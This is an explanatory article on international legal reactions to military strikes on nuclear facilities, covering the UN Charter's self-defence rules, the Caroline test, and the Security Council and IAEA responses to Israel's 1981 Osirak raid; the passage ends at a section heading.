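# International legal reactions to military strikes on nuclear facilities, from Osirak to Iran

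## The rules on force, and how state reactions become law

A military strike on a nuclear facility is an attack by one state on another's reactor, enrichment plant or nuclear research site, usually to destroy or delay what the attacker takes to be a weapons programme. Since 1980, Iran, Iraq, Israel and the United States have bombed such sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran. Other governments condemned some of these strikes immediately but said almost nothing about others.

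No international court can require every state to appear before it, so the job of judging a raid falls mostly to other governments. They respond in the UN Security Council, at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or through their foreign ministries. Their reactions determine how a particular strike is remembered and can, over time, change what is lawful.

### The ban on force and its exceptions

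The rules on force start with the United Nations Charter, a 1945 treaty to which almost every state belongs. Article 2(4) forbids members "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. States also accept this ban as unwritten law (Chinkin and Kaldor 2017, *Self-Defence as a Justification for War*), so it does not depend on the treaty alone.

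The Charter's ban on force has two working exceptions. One is force that the Security Council authorises after finding a threat to the peace. The Council has fifteen members and needs nine votes to act, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block a decision by voting against it. A party to a dispute must abstain from votes recommending a peaceful settlement, but not from votes on enforcement. A permanent member that has bombed another state can therefore veto measures against itself or an ally.

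The other exception is self-defence. Article 51 preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs". The right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace, and a state using it must report to the Council immediately. Governments normally put their legal case on record in this report, known as the Article 51 letter.

Most legal argument about strikes on nuclear sites comes back to those five words about an armed attack. Nolte and Randelzhofer (2012) set out the prevailing reading in *Article 51*, a chapter of a standard commentary on the Charter. An "armed attack" is graver than a "use of force", so a state that suffers a minor border incident may complain to the Council or defend itself on its own soil, but may not send its forces across the border. This limit is meant to prevent escalation. The International Court of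 Justice, the UN's principal court, took this view in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States (1986) and again in the *Oil Platforms* case between Iran and the United States (2003). Wilmshurst (2005) disagrees in *Principles of International Law on the Use of Force by States*, which she drew up at the London institute Chatham House after consulting a group of mostly British lawyers and scholars. She holds that any use of armed force by a state can be an armed attack, and that a small scale matters mainly because it suggests the force was used by mistake.

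A second dispute concerns the word "inherent" in Article 51. The prevailing reading is that the article contains the whole right of self-defence, so the right does not exist without an armed attack. Opponents take "inherent" to mean that an older and wider right survived the Charter. Nolte and Randelzhofer answer that the older right was so vague that keeping it would bring back much of the unilateral force the Charter was written to end.

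### The *Caroline* letters, necessity and proportionality

The usual evidence for the scope of the older right of self-defence is the dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer. In 1837 Britain was facing a rebellion in Canada. Rebels, most of them American, held an island on the British side of the Niagara River, and the *Caroline* had been hired to bring them men and munitions. Green recounts in *Docking the Caroline* that British-Canadian forces crossed into the United States on 29 December, set fire to the steamer at its dock and sent it over Niagara Falls, and that one American died.

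In April 1841, years after the raid, the US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, wrote to the British minister in Washington, Henry Fox, that Britain would have to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It would also have to show that its forces had done "nothing unreasonable or excessive". Webster quoted the passage in July 1842 to a special British envoy, Lord Ashburton, who accepted the principles and maintained that the raid had met them.

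Lawyers have treated Webster's sentence as the test for striking first ever since, though it is an odd foundation. Green collects the doubts: governments of the time claimed a looser right of "self-preservation", an exchange between two of them could hardly bind the rest, and the formula did not figure prominently in what states did over the following decades. He concludes that the formula is not itself the modern law but remains a useful tool for understanding it. Read literally, the formula is also extremely strict, since an air raid that took weeks to plan would fail its requirement that there be no moment for deliberation.

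Two requirements associated with the letters are better established, because the International Court has called both settled customary law. The first is necessity, which means that force must be the only practical way to stop or avert the attack. In Wilmshurst's account, this requires that peaceful means have failed or are unavailable. Extracts in *A Return to the Caroline Correspondence, 1838–1842* (2017), a handout for a memorial lecture, show that the Court has applied this requirement with some rigour. In the Nicaragua case it noted that the United States had acted months after the offensive it claimed to be answering had collapsed. In *Oil Platforms* it noted that the United States had never complained to Iran about military activity on the platforms it later attacked, and had hit one of them as a "target of opportunity". A government that says it had to bomb a reactor can likewise expect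 to be asked what it tried beforehand and why it could not wait.

Proportionality limits how much force a state may use. The Court's formula compares the response with the armed attack that provoked it, while Webster and Wilmshurst allow only the force needed to end or avert the attack. When no attack has yet occurred, only the second test is of much use.

### Striking before an attack

Anticipatory self-defence is force against an armed attack that is imminent but has not begun. Suppose country A has fuelled its missiles, announced that war will begin at dawn and turned away every mediator. If its neighbour B destroys the launchers during the night, B has acted in anticipatory self-defence.

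Preventive self-defence is force against a threat that may develop later. Suppose instead that A is building a reactor that could yield plutonium for a bomb in four or five years. A's leaders are hostile to B, but they have no weapon and have not decided to attack anyone. If B bombs the building site, it has acted preventively.

Lawyers disagree about whether even B's night raid on the launchers is lawful. One school reads Article 51 literally and holds that the right of self-defence has not arisen, because no attack has occurred. Deeks (2015), in *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, gives the reasons behind that position: a clear line is easier to police than a vague one, states ought to take threats to the Council before they mature, and two neighbours that fear each other have a reason to hurry if each may strike first. The International Court expressly left the question open in 1986.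 The opposing school replies that no government able to prevent an attack will wait for it. Wilmshurst describes the right to act against an imminent attack as "widely, though not universally, accepted", and Deeks considers the view that states must wait to be attacked a minority one now.

The schools differ less than they seem to. Wilmshurst notes that many lawyers who require an actual attack before self-defence would say that one has begun once preparations are far advanced and the intent and capability exist. On that view, too, B could lawfully destroy the launchers.

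Preventive force has far fewer defenders. Wilmshurst finds that it "has no basis in international law", and adds that if the threat never materialises, nobody can judge afterwards whether the force was justified. In 2004, a panel of senior figures advising the UN Secretary-General concluded that a state with a good case for preventive action should take that case to the Security Council. The main statement in favour of preventive force is the 2002 US National Security Strategy, in which the United States claimed a right to act "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". It argued that a state facing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons may lose any chance to defend itself if it waits for certainty.

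In practice, much of the dispute is over how broadly to interpret "imminent". Deeks describes an intermediate position, which she calls "pre-emptive self-defence", under which a state may use force in its last window of opportunity against an enemy that has both the intent and the capacity to attack. Wilmshurst's account of imminence partly allows for this, because she considers whether further delay would leave the threatened state unable to defend itself and how grave the threatened attack is. In her view, a state may not strike another merely for possessing weapons of mass destruction without hostile intent, though the difficulty of judging intent and the consequences of a mistake are both relevant. States that accept the right have seldom specified its limits. In 2022 Crisis Response Journal's *Multilateral consensus needed urgently* reported a study by Chris O'Meara, a lawyer at the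 University of Exeter, that urged Britain and its allies to explain how they would respond to "imminent" attacks.

At nuclear sites, the last window to strike may be closing while any attack by the target is still years away, and it is the attack that has to be imminent. According to the BESA Center's *Israel's Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran*, from an Israeli research institute, Israel bombed the Iraqi reactor in 1981 just before it was fuelled and the Syrian one in 2007 just before it was activated. Bombing a reactor once it is running risks spreading radioactive material, so the attacker's opportunity really is closing at that stage. But a state with a newly fuelled reactor is still some way from having a bomb, and further from deciding to use one.

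### How reactions become law

International law includes customary law as well as treaties. Customary law is unwritten and forms from a general practice of states that they accept as law. The International Law Commission is a body of jurists elected by the UN General Assembly. Its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018) require separate evidence of the general practice and of its acceptance as law to show that a customary rule exists.

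A rule of customary international law has two elements. The first is practice, which must be widespread, representative and consistent, though it need not be old. The second is *opinio juris*, the belief that the practice is legally required or permitted. Governments roll out red carpets for visiting presidents, but this is not custom because no one supposes that the law demands it. Their restraint in not prosecuting one another's ambassadors is custom, since they believe the law requires it.

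State practice includes words as well as actions, so diplomatic letters and conduct around UN resolutions count alongside military operations. The International Law Commission recognises no fixed ranking among these forms. A protest by a state with no air force is therefore also practice, and it can be evidence of *opinio juris* if the state objects on legal grounds.

A state that bombs a reactor and claims a right to do so supplies only one instance of practice and one legal opinion, so the effect on the law depends on how other states react. If they call the strike a breach, it remains a violation and their response strengthens the existing rule. If they accept the claim, and keep accepting similar ones, the rule may begin to change. Silence can also count as acceptance if states were able to react and the circumstances called for a reaction.

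Reactions can also affect how Article 51 itself is interpreted, because treaty law takes account of later practice that shows the parties agree on a treaty's meaning. Nolte and Randelzhofer argue that a few incidents in which some states assert a new reading are not enough to establish it, even if other states do not immediately or clearly object. In their view, the new reading would have to be "generally accepted" or amount to an "established practice".

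Reactions therefore differ in their value as evidence of what states think the law is. A government may deplore a raid because it fears radiation or a wider war, or keep quiet to please an ally, and neither reaction is much evidence of its legal view. A statement that a strike violated the Charter, or was lawful self-defence, is much better evidence than an expression of grave concern. A resolution cannot create custom by itself, according to the Commission, but it can be evidence of what states accept as law, and so can the speeches and votes that go with it.

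### Two separate bodies of law

The rules discussed so far belong to *jus ad bellum*, the law on whether a state may use force against another. The laws of war, also called *jus in bello* or international humanitarian law, govern how the parties may use force once an armed conflict exists, and they bind both attacker and defender. The parties may aim attacks only at military objectives. A building or other object qualifies only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage.

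A strike can comply with the Charter's rules on force but violate the laws of war, or the reverse. A state with no right to attack would break the Charter even if it destroyed a weapons workshop at night without hurting a single civilian. If a state lawfully resisting an invasion bombed a working power reactor and contaminated a city, its right to self-defence would not excuse the attack. The word "proportionality" causes confusion because it appears in both bodies of law. In the laws of war, it forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, which is a different test from proportionality in self-defence.

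### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and safeguards

Nuclear sites also have their own rules. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and keep the right to civilian nuclear energy. They must also accept safeguards, which are IAEA inspections and accounting to check whether nuclear material is being diverted to weapons. Iraq, Syria and Iran were all parties when their sites were attacked; Israel has never joined. An attack does not end a state's duty to accept safeguards, and the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Facilities* notes that Iran is still legally required to implement a safeguards agreement. Two political bodies direct the IAEA. The General Conference, made up of all member states, meets once a year. The Board of Governors, which has 35 members according to Arab News'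 *No sign Iran’s nuclear sites were hit, IAEA says*, meets more often and can find a state in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement and report it to the Security Council. Neither body can authorise force, and a breach of safeguards is not in itself an armed attack.

### The strikes since 1980

Iran was the first state in the Middle East to bomb an enemy's nuclear site. The raid came eight days after Iraq's invasion, according to JTA, a Jewish news agency. USC Dornsife, part of the University of Southern California, identifies the target as the Tuwaitha research centre, where Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor the following year. The dates of Iraq's raids on Iran's unfinished Bushehr reactor are less certain. Rodman, writing on a *Times of Israel* blog, counts six or seven between 1984 and 1987, while other accounts say the raids continued into 1988.

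L'Orient Today, a Lebanese news outlet, lists the sites that the United States bombed in June 2025, and the IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran* (2025) lists those damaged in the Israeli attacks that month. The next war began on 28 February 2026, and a conditional ceasefire followed on 8 April, according to the House of Commons Library, the British parliament's research service. Early in that war the IAEA confirmed damage to entrance buildings at Natanz, World Nuclear News reported in *IAEA: Nuclear diplomacy is hard, but never impossible*. Fighting later resumed, according to the House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026). The account of a July strike on the unfinished Darkhovin power plant comes from Iran, and Naharnet reported it in *Iran calls on IAEA to condemn strikes on under-construction nuclear site* (2026). On 3 November, Croucher (2026) reported in *Iran's real fortification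 at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt* that President Trump was weighing a strike on a tunnel complex near Natanz.

| Date | Site | Attacker | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 1980 | Tuwaitha research centre, Iraq | Iran | Iran–Iraq War |
| 7 June 1981 | Osirak reactor at Tuwaitha, Iraq | Israel | No open fighting between the two states |
| 1984 to 1988 | Bushehr power reactor, Iran (unfinished) | Iraq | Iran–Iraq War; several raids |
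| From January 1991 | Tuwaitha research centre, Iraq | US-led coalition | Gulf War, after the Security Council authorised force to free Kuwait |
| 6 September 2007 | al-Kibar reactor, Syria (nearly complete) | Israel | No open fighting between the two states |
| From 13 June 2025 | Natanz, Isfahan, Arak and Tehran, Iran | Israel | Start of a 12-day war |
| 22 June 2025 | Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, Iran | United States | US entry into that war |
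| From 28 February 2026 | Natanz, Iran | Israel and the United States | Start of a new war |
| July 2026 | Darkhovin power plant, Iran (unfinished) | United States, according to Iran | After the April ceasefire |

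## The Security Council's condemnation of the 1981 Osirak raid

Late on Sunday, 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft crossed Jordanian and Saudi airspace and bombed Osirak, a research reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. The reactor stood at Tuwaitha, just outside Baghdad, and had not yet started up. The raid largely destroyed it and killed several Iraqis and a French technician. Israel claimed responsibility the next day, and Iraq took its complaint to the Security Council, which held nine meetings between 12 and 19 June. The record of the UN Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981), the last of the nine, shows that more than fifty speakers took part before all fifteen members voted to condemn the raid.

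### Israel's case

Yehuda Blum, Israel's ambassador and a professor of international law, presented his government's defence to the Security Council on 12 June. He began with the reactor's purpose, saying that in 1974 Iraq had asked for a 500-megawatt reactor of a type developed to make weapons plutonium, and had settled for Osirak when the supplier refused. Iraq had insisted on fuel enriched to 93 per cent, which is weapons grade, and had refused a lower grade when the supplier offered it in 1979. It was also buying a "hot cell", a laboratory for extracting plutonium from irradiated uranium, although it had plenty of oil and no plans for commercial nuclear power. Blum calculated that Iraq could make three or four bombs from the reactor's fuel, or one plutonium bomb a year, and would have had a weapons capability by the mid-1980s.

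He also said that diplomacy had failed. By his account, Israel had urged the European suppliers to stop, asked friendly governments to use their influence and raised the matter in the UN General Assembly, but Iraq's programme had accelerated.

Blum defended the timing of the raid by telling the Council that Osirak would have started up within weeks, and by the beginning of September at the latest. He said an attack after that would have covered Baghdad in radioactive fallout, and that Israel had left alone two smaller Iraqi reactors for the same reason, since they were already running. The pilots struck late on a Sunday because Israel expected the foreign staff to have gone home.

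By this account Israel was about to lose its opportunity to strike, but an Iraqi bomb was still years away. The *Caroline* formula could not cover such a case, so Blum argued that Article 51 preserved an older, wider right of self-defence. He quoted Sir Humphrey Waldock, then president of the International Court of Justice, who had written that it would be a "travesty" to make a state wait for "the first and perhaps fatal blow". When other speakers cited the *Caroline* against him, he replied that a rule from the 1830s was absurd in an age of nuclear weapons.

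Minutes before the debate closed, Iraq's delegate Al-Qaysi read the whole Waldock passage to the UN Security Council, including the sentences that Blum had cut. In them Waldock wrote that a threatened state has an "imperative duty" to bring the danger to the UN, and that it may strike first only if the UN's response is blocked, late or inadequate and the attack is also "manifestly imminent" under the strict *Caroline* doctrine. Waldock, Blum's best authority, had therefore required the conditions that Blum wanted to relax.

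Blum also argued that Iraq could not claim the protections of peace, whether or not it was building a bomb, because it had considered itself at war with Israel since 1948 and had refused to sign an armistice. Algeria's delegate, Mohammed Bedjaoui, replied in the Security Council that war brings its own obligations, and that a research centre under international inspection should not have been a target even in wartime. Uganda's delegate, Olara Otunnu, pointed to the General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression, which covers bombardment of another state with or without a declaration of war.

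### Could Iraq have made a bomb at Osirak?

Sigvard Eklund, the IAEA's Director General, told the UN Security Council on 19 June that inspectors had accounted for all the nuclear material on their last visit, in January. He described two ways Iraq could have cheated. It could have removed the reactor's highly enriched fuel, but inspectors counted and identified the fuel elements on delivery and kept checking them afterwards. Or it could have surrounded the core with a blanket of natural or depleted uranium, part of which would have turned into plutonium. Eklund thought this might yield up to about 8 kilograms of plutonium a year, the quantity the IAEA treats as significant for a weapon, but a visual inspection would have revealed the blanket.

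Eklund also rebutted an Israeli claim about a secret laboratory under the reactor. Israel had first said it was 40 metres down, then corrected the figure to four. Eklund said the inspectors knew the space well. It was a maintenance vault for the machinery that moved the control rods, and its thick concrete and steel ceiling made it useless for producing plutonium.

Blum argued that the inspections were inadequate. Citing a memorandum by three French scientists, he told the Council that inspectors would visit a reactor of this size only three or four times a year, with notice, and could see only what Iraq had declared. Iraq could reject individual inspectors, and in November 1980, early in its war with Iran, it had told the IAEA that inspectors could not come to Baghdad for the time being. Eklund and Blum roughly agreed that the reactor could produce enough plutonium for a bomb in about a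 year, but they disagreed over whether Iraq could have done so undetected.

France, which had built the reactor, sided with Eklund. Its ambassador told the UN Security Council (*2282nd Meeting*, 1981) that making plutonium there would have required radically altering the installation and handling several tons of dangerously irradiated material, and that inspectors would have discovered the attempt before it succeeded. He added that a country that wanted a bomb had simpler ways to get one, such as buying centrifuges to enrich uranium.

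### How other governments replied

Iraq's foreign minister, Saadoun Hammadi, told the UN Security Council that the raid was "a clear-cut act of premeditated aggression." Besides condemnation, he asked for mandatory sanctions, international inspection of Israel's own nuclear installations, and an end to all military and technical help that might encourage Israel, especially help from the United States. He also said that Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, had promised to destroy the reactor again if Iraq rebuilt it.

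Britain's ambassador, Sir Anthony Parsons, told the UN Security Council that the raid was not a response to an armed attack and that there had been "no instant or overwhelming necessity" for it. He quoted his prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, who had called the raid "a grave breach of international law".

The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, condemned the raid too, but on narrower grounds. She told the UN Security Council that "diplomatic means available to Israel had not been exhausted", and after the vote she explained that the United States judged Israel to have violated the Charter for this reason. She softened the criticism by describing Israel as a valued ally and quoting President Reagan's remark that it "might have sincerely believed it was a defensive move". She did not say in either of her speeches that day whether a state's military capacity could ever justify attacking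 it.

Several delegates worried more about the rule that Israel's argument would create than about Iraq. Noel Dorr of Ireland asked at the UN Security Council's *2283rd Meeting* (1981) whether Iraq would then be free to bomb Israel, which many governments believed already had nuclear weapons. "In terms of strict logic, it is not easy to refute," he said of that argument. He could think of at least three occasions since 1945 when a country must have been tempted to strike a rival about to acquire the bomb but held back. Spain's delegate gave a similar warning, and China's said that Israel would be free to bomb any factory it imagined to be working against it.

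Blum maintained that much of the condemnation was insincere. He told the UN Security Council that several governments in the Middle East and beyond were "sleeping more easily", whatever they said in public. The charge matters legally because an insincere condemnation is poor evidence of *opinio juris*. Parsons denied it for Britain, saying that his government did not believe Iraq had been capable of making fissile material for weapons. Dorr said he was explaining Ireland's reasons at length because people doubted the critics' sincerity. Private relief would not prove that a condemnation was insincere, since a government can welcome the result of an act it considers illegal.

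### What the Council decided

The UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 487* on 19 June 1981 by a show of hands, after members had agreed the text in consultations. In the preamble, the Council noted that Iraq had been a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970 and that, according to the IAEA, safeguards there had worked satisfactorily. It also noted that Israel had not joined the treaty, and quoted the UN Charter's ban on force in full.

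1. The Council "strongly condemns" the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter and of accepted standards of behaviour between states. This is a finding of illegality and not just an expression of regret.
2. It calls on Israel to refrain from "any such acts or threats thereof", which also covers Begin's promise to bomb a rebuilt reactor.
3. It considers the attack "a serious threat" to the whole safeguards regime. Eklund had argued that Israel, a state outside the treaty, had in effect attacked the inspection system by acting as if its findings were worthless. The IAEA's Board of Governors had already condemned the raid on 12 June.
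4. It recognises the "inalienable sovereign right" of Iraq and all other states, especially developing countries, to nuclear programmes for peaceful purposes. The paragraph ties that right to the aim of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, so it gives no cover to a weapons programme.
5. It calls on Israel "urgently" to place its own nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards.
6. It considers Iraq entitled to "appropriate redress" for the destruction, for which Israel had acknowledged responsibility.
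7. It asks the Secretary-General to keep the Council informed of how states carry the resolution out.

The fifth paragraph calls on Israel to place its own nuclear facilities under international safeguards. Many speakers had remarked that a country which refused inspection had bombed one which accepted it. Otunnu compared Israel's proposal for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons to an armed bandit lecturing a courtroom on obeying the law. Blum objected that the Council was demanding of Israel what some of its own members, including permanent ones, had not done. He had a point, since France and China, like Israel, had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel has never put its main nuclear site, at Dimona, under safeguards.

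### What the resolution left out

The Council imposed no sanctions, although Iraq, the Soviet Union, Uganda, East Germany and many others had asked for measures under Chapter VII of the Charter, which allows it to impose binding penalties. Most speakers had used the word "aggression", but the Council did not. The omission mattered legally because a formal finding of aggression is one of the grounds on which the Council can order such measures.

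The resolution did not use the word "aggression" or invoke Chapter VII, mainly because of the threat of an American veto. Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador, told the Council that Washington would accept no decision that "harmed Israel's basic interests" or was "unfairly punitive". Hammadi of Iraq openly blamed the veto threat and said his government was not satisfied. Irumba of Uganda would have preferred to include both, but said his country supported the text because Iraq found it acceptable.

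American opposition was only one obstacle to sanctions. On 15 June, France proposed a resolution that would condemn the raid, appeal to Israel to stop such attacks and provide for reparation for the damage. Britain agreed, and neither country proposed sanctions. Dorr, who firmly condemned the raid, told the UN Security Council that he doubted mandatory sanctions would be wise given the state of the Middle East. The final text is close to the French outline, with added passages on safeguards and peaceful nuclear energy.

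The Council also did not mention Article 51. Israel had based its whole legal case on self-defence, and the Council implicitly rejected that case by finding a clear violation of the Charter, without saying which part of the argument had failed.

Dorr had predicted that Iraq would not obtain redress, and no payment to Iraq is on record. After the vote, Kirkpatrick added a reservation that the question of redress had to be seen in "the full legal context" of relations in the region. Blum asked what reward a country deserved for planning the nuclear destruction of another, and said that Israel would treat the resolution "with the respect it deserves". In 2009, after Saddam Hussein's fall, Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki's government was still seeking compensation from Israel, citing Resolution 487.

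The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, went further on 13 November 1981. In Resolution 36/27 it called the raid an act of aggression, demanded that Israel pay prompt compensation, repeated a call for states to stop supplying Israel with arms, and asked the Security Council to take enforcement action. The resolution passed by 109 votes to 2, with Israel and the United States against and 34 states abstaining. The Assembly can only recommend such steps, and the Council did not take them. The stronger wording also lost the unanimous support that the Council's resolution had received in June, so the milder resolution is a better guide to what states agreed on.

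### Which rule were states applying?

Lawyers can read the unanimous vote in two ways. States may have rejected preventive self-defence in principle, many because they believed the right begins only with an armed attack. Or many may have accepted anticipatory self-defence against an imminent attack, but found that Israel had not faced one. Because the resolution gives no reasons, the evidence for either reading comes from the speeches.

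Mexico's ambassador, Porfirio Muñoz Ledo, told the UN Security Council that a state could not invoke self-defence "when no armed attack has taken place", and that the UN Charter had permanently abolished preventive war. Spain agreed, telling the Council that Article 51 limits self-defence to cases of armed attack and that any wider right would make a state "judge, party and policeman" over another.

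Other states rejected preventive attacks in equally sweeping terms. Yugoslavia, a leader of the non-aligned movement of states outside the Cold War blocs, told the UN Security Council that if members endorsed the argument even in part, "no country could be safe". Romania called the doctrine of preventive war totally unacceptable, and the Soviet ambassador compared it with the excuses of a 1930s aggressor, which he did not name. These speeches fit the first reading, but none of the speakers said whether a state may strike first when an attack on it is imminent.

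Statements by Britain and two African states best support the second reading. Parsons said that Iraq had not attacked Israel, but he also denied that there was an "instant or overwhelming necessity". Those are Webster's words from the *Caroline* letters, and they would have been irrelevant if only an actual attack counted. Niger's ambassador, Idé Oumarou, said at the UN Security Council's *2284th Meeting* (1981) that there was no legitimate self-defence because Israel "was in no way facing an imminent attack, irrefutably proved and demonstrated". Abdul Koroma of Sierra Leone told the Council that a plea of self-defence fails where no armed attack "has taken place or is imminent", and added that Israel itself had argued this before the Council in 1951.

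A lawyer who shows that a claim fails the other side's test has not thereby accepted that test. Israel had invoked both general international law and Article 51, so Uganda's Otunnu answered it on each. He told the UN Security Council that the many months of planning and rehearsal described by Begin and his air force commander were plainly inconsistent with the *Caroline* rule. He then argued that the Charter required an armed attack, and said he could recall no case in which the Council had accepted self-defence without one. Four days later Irumba, also speaking for Uganda, referred to the "lax principles of customary international law", which does not sound like an endorsement. Uganda therefore belongs with Mexico and Spain, even though it quoted Webster at length. Koroma may have been arguing in the same way when he used Israel's words against it, though he also stated the *Caroline* test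 in his own voice as a long-accepted rule.

Speaking for Ireland, Dorr neither accepted nor rejected Israel's argument that modern weapons require Article 51 to cover imminent attacks, because "the present claim goes well beyond this". Israel was assuming that Iraq would secretly build a bomb within three to five years and would then use it, despite the harm to Iraq and to neighbouring Arab populations. He called self-defence "impossibly wide" if it covered such a chain of possibilities, as judged by the threatened state alone.

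The two readings therefore conflict only over imminent attacks, on which states in the debate were divided. Both rule out preventive force, because a reactor that might contribute to a bomb some years later is neither an actual attack nor an imminent one.

Kirkpatrick, speaking for the United States, objected that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means, but she did not discuss imminence. On her reasoning, a government that had tried every diplomatic route and failed might still have a case for bombing a reactor years before any attack, and Blum had claimed that Israel was in this position. Japan's ambassador also concentrated on peaceful means, saying that Israel should have taken its suspicions to the IAEA before it used force. Neither statement accepted preventive self-defence or ruled it out, and the United States had shaped the resolution through its veto power.

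The vote may also have depended on Iraq's good standing with the inspectors, which the Council recorded in the resolution's preamble. However, Dorr considered Israel's claim too wide even if Iraq was building a bomb, and the Philippine delegate said he would find it "extremely difficult to accept Israel's reasons for the armed attack" even if the reactor was meant for bombs and about to start up. Muñoz Ledo, Parsons and the Soviet ambassador all relied partly on the IAEA's clean report, and Thatcher called it a tragedy of the case that neither signing the treaty nor accepting inspection had protected Iraq. Because the inspectors had reported no violation, nobody in 1981 had to decide how to respond to a raid on a country caught breaking the rules.

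## IAEA resolutions against attacks on nuclear installations, 1981 to 2009

The IAEA had its own reason to object to the Osirak raid, because Israel had bombed a site that the Agency's inspectors had checked and passed. Its Director General, Sigvard Eklund, reported to the Board of Governors on 9 June 1981, two days after the attack. On 19 June he told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no sign of Iraq breaking the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that the Agency had faced no more serious matter since its founding. Inspectors who went to Baghdad after the raid could not approach the damaged store of nuclear material, because they suspected unexploded bombs and could not sign the waiver of liability that Iraq wanted.

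### Measures against Israel

The Board's resolution of 12 June appears in the IAEA's *Military Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Research Centre* (1981). The Board recalled the UN Charter's ban on force and Eklund's statement that Iraq had met its safeguards obligations, then strongly condemned Israel for a "premeditated and unjustified attack". It also recommended that the General Conference end technical assistance to Israel and consider suspending its membership rights.

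The U.S. State Department's *Israel Escapes IAEA Suspension This Year* (1981), a confidential report since declassified, describes how Iraq sought Israel's expulsion from the IAEA but settled for a weaker resolution. Many developing countries thought expulsion would hinder efforts to bring Israel under inspection, so they asked for suspension instead. The United States warned that if suspension passed, it would leave the conference and reconsider its participation in the Agency, and it lobbied until it had the votes to block the required two-thirds majority. The resolution Iraq accepted ended technical assistance to Israel, worth about $145,000 in 1980, and postponed the question of suspension for a year.

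In a resolution adopted on 26 September 1981, the IAEA General Conference called Israel's raid on Osirak an attack on the Agency itself and an "act of aggression", a term the Security Council had avoided. The ten European Community members and Japan abstained. According to the US State Department, most of the states that abstained or voted against the resolution gave legal or procedural reasons, and disapproval of the raid was virtually universal.

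The Conference considered suspending Israel again in September 1982, and the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Fifth Plenary Meeting* (1983) contains the legal arguments. The Agency's Statute allows members to suspend a state that has "persistently violated" it, on the Board's recommendation. The American delegate argued that the raid had broken no specific article of the Statute, that a single raid could not be a persistent violation, and that the Board had recommended only that members consider the matter. Iraq answered that the suspension clause would be meaningless if the Agency had to keep every member whatever it did. Belgium called the raid "piracy and aggression" but voted against suspension because it believed UN bodies should include every state. The proposal fell four votes short.

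That afternoon Iraq made a proposal that needed only a simple majority. It asked the Conference to reject the credentials of Israel's delegates, arguing that Israel could not represent the territories it had annexed. The IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1983) shows a tie of 40 to 40, which defeated the proposal. Madagascar's delegate then said he had been in the room and wished to vote yes. On the legal director's advice, the president counted the vote even though he had already announced the result. The Conference therefore rejected Israel's credentials, and the American, British and Italian delegations walked out.

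The vote had little practical effect on Israel. The conference had an hour left and Israel remained a member, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US tries to get back into UN's anti-A-bomb agency*. The United States boycotted the Agency until President Reagan decided to return in February 1983. Iraq had based its challenge on the occupied territories, so the vote is poor evidence of what states thought about bombing reactors.

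### Israel's assurance

The dispute continued because Prime Minister Begin had threatened to bomb the reactor again if Iraq rebuilt it. In 1983 Israel told the UN Secretary-General that it had no policy of attacking nuclear facilities. Syria's delegate replied that Israel had never claimed to have a policy of attacking them before 1981 either. In the IAEA's *Consequences of the Israeli Military Attack on the Iraqi Nuclear Research Reactor* (1983), the Conference told Israel to withdraw the threat within a year or lose Agency research contracts, equipment sales and meetings. In 1984 it asked Director General Hans Blix to seek an undertaking from Israel in person.

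Israel answered in a letter of 23 September 1985 and a statement to the Conference three days later. It declared that under its "stated policy" it would not attack or threaten "any nuclear facilities devoted to peaceful purposes", in the Middle East or anywhere else, and specifically included Iraq. It added that IAEA safeguards brought "evidence of the peaceful operation of a facility".

The debate in the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Eightieth Plenary Meeting* (1986) was mainly about who would decide whether a facility was peaceful. Syria's delegate said that "evidence" was weaker than "the evidence", and that Israel's stated policy had already led it to bomb one reactor. Iraq quoted an Israeli ambassador who had told a news agency that the IAEA's opinion would be "a very strong indication" of peaceful use, but had not accepted it as final. Iran's delegate argued that if safeguards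 were the proof of peaceful use, Israel's own uninspected facilities must be military. Jamaica, which had supported Iraq in earlier years, considered the letter a binding commitment.

The Conference rejected Iraq's proposal to impose the measures threatened in 1983. It instead adopted a Nordic text, *Consequences of the Israeli Military Attack on the Iraqi Nuclear Research Reactor*, which noted that Israel "has thereby committed itself not to attack peaceful nuclear facilities". Only 30 of the 87 participating delegations voted for it.

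| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1981 | End technical assistance to Israel; consider suspension in a year | 51 | 8 | 27 | Adopted |
| September 1982 | Suspend Israel's membership rights | 43 | 27 | 16 | Failed; needed 47 |
| September 1982 | Reject Israel's credentials | 41 | 39 | 5 | Adopted |
| October 1983 | Threaten to end contracts, purchases and meetings | 49 | 24 | 17 | Adopted |
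| September 1985 | Carry out that threat | 41 | 30 | 19 | Failed; needed 48 |
| September 1985 | Note Israel's assurance | 30 | 21 | 36 | Adopted |

The International Court of Justice held in 1974 that a state can bind itself by a unilateral promise, and that France had done so through its public statements about ending its atmospheric nuclear tests. Israel's promise could also have been binding, since its delegate spoke on the instructions of his foreign minister. But Israel had promised only to spare peaceful facilities, and had kept the right to judge which ones were peaceful. It had always maintained that Osirak was meant for weapons, so on its own view it could have bombed a rebuilt Osirak without breaking its promise.

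### The general resolutions

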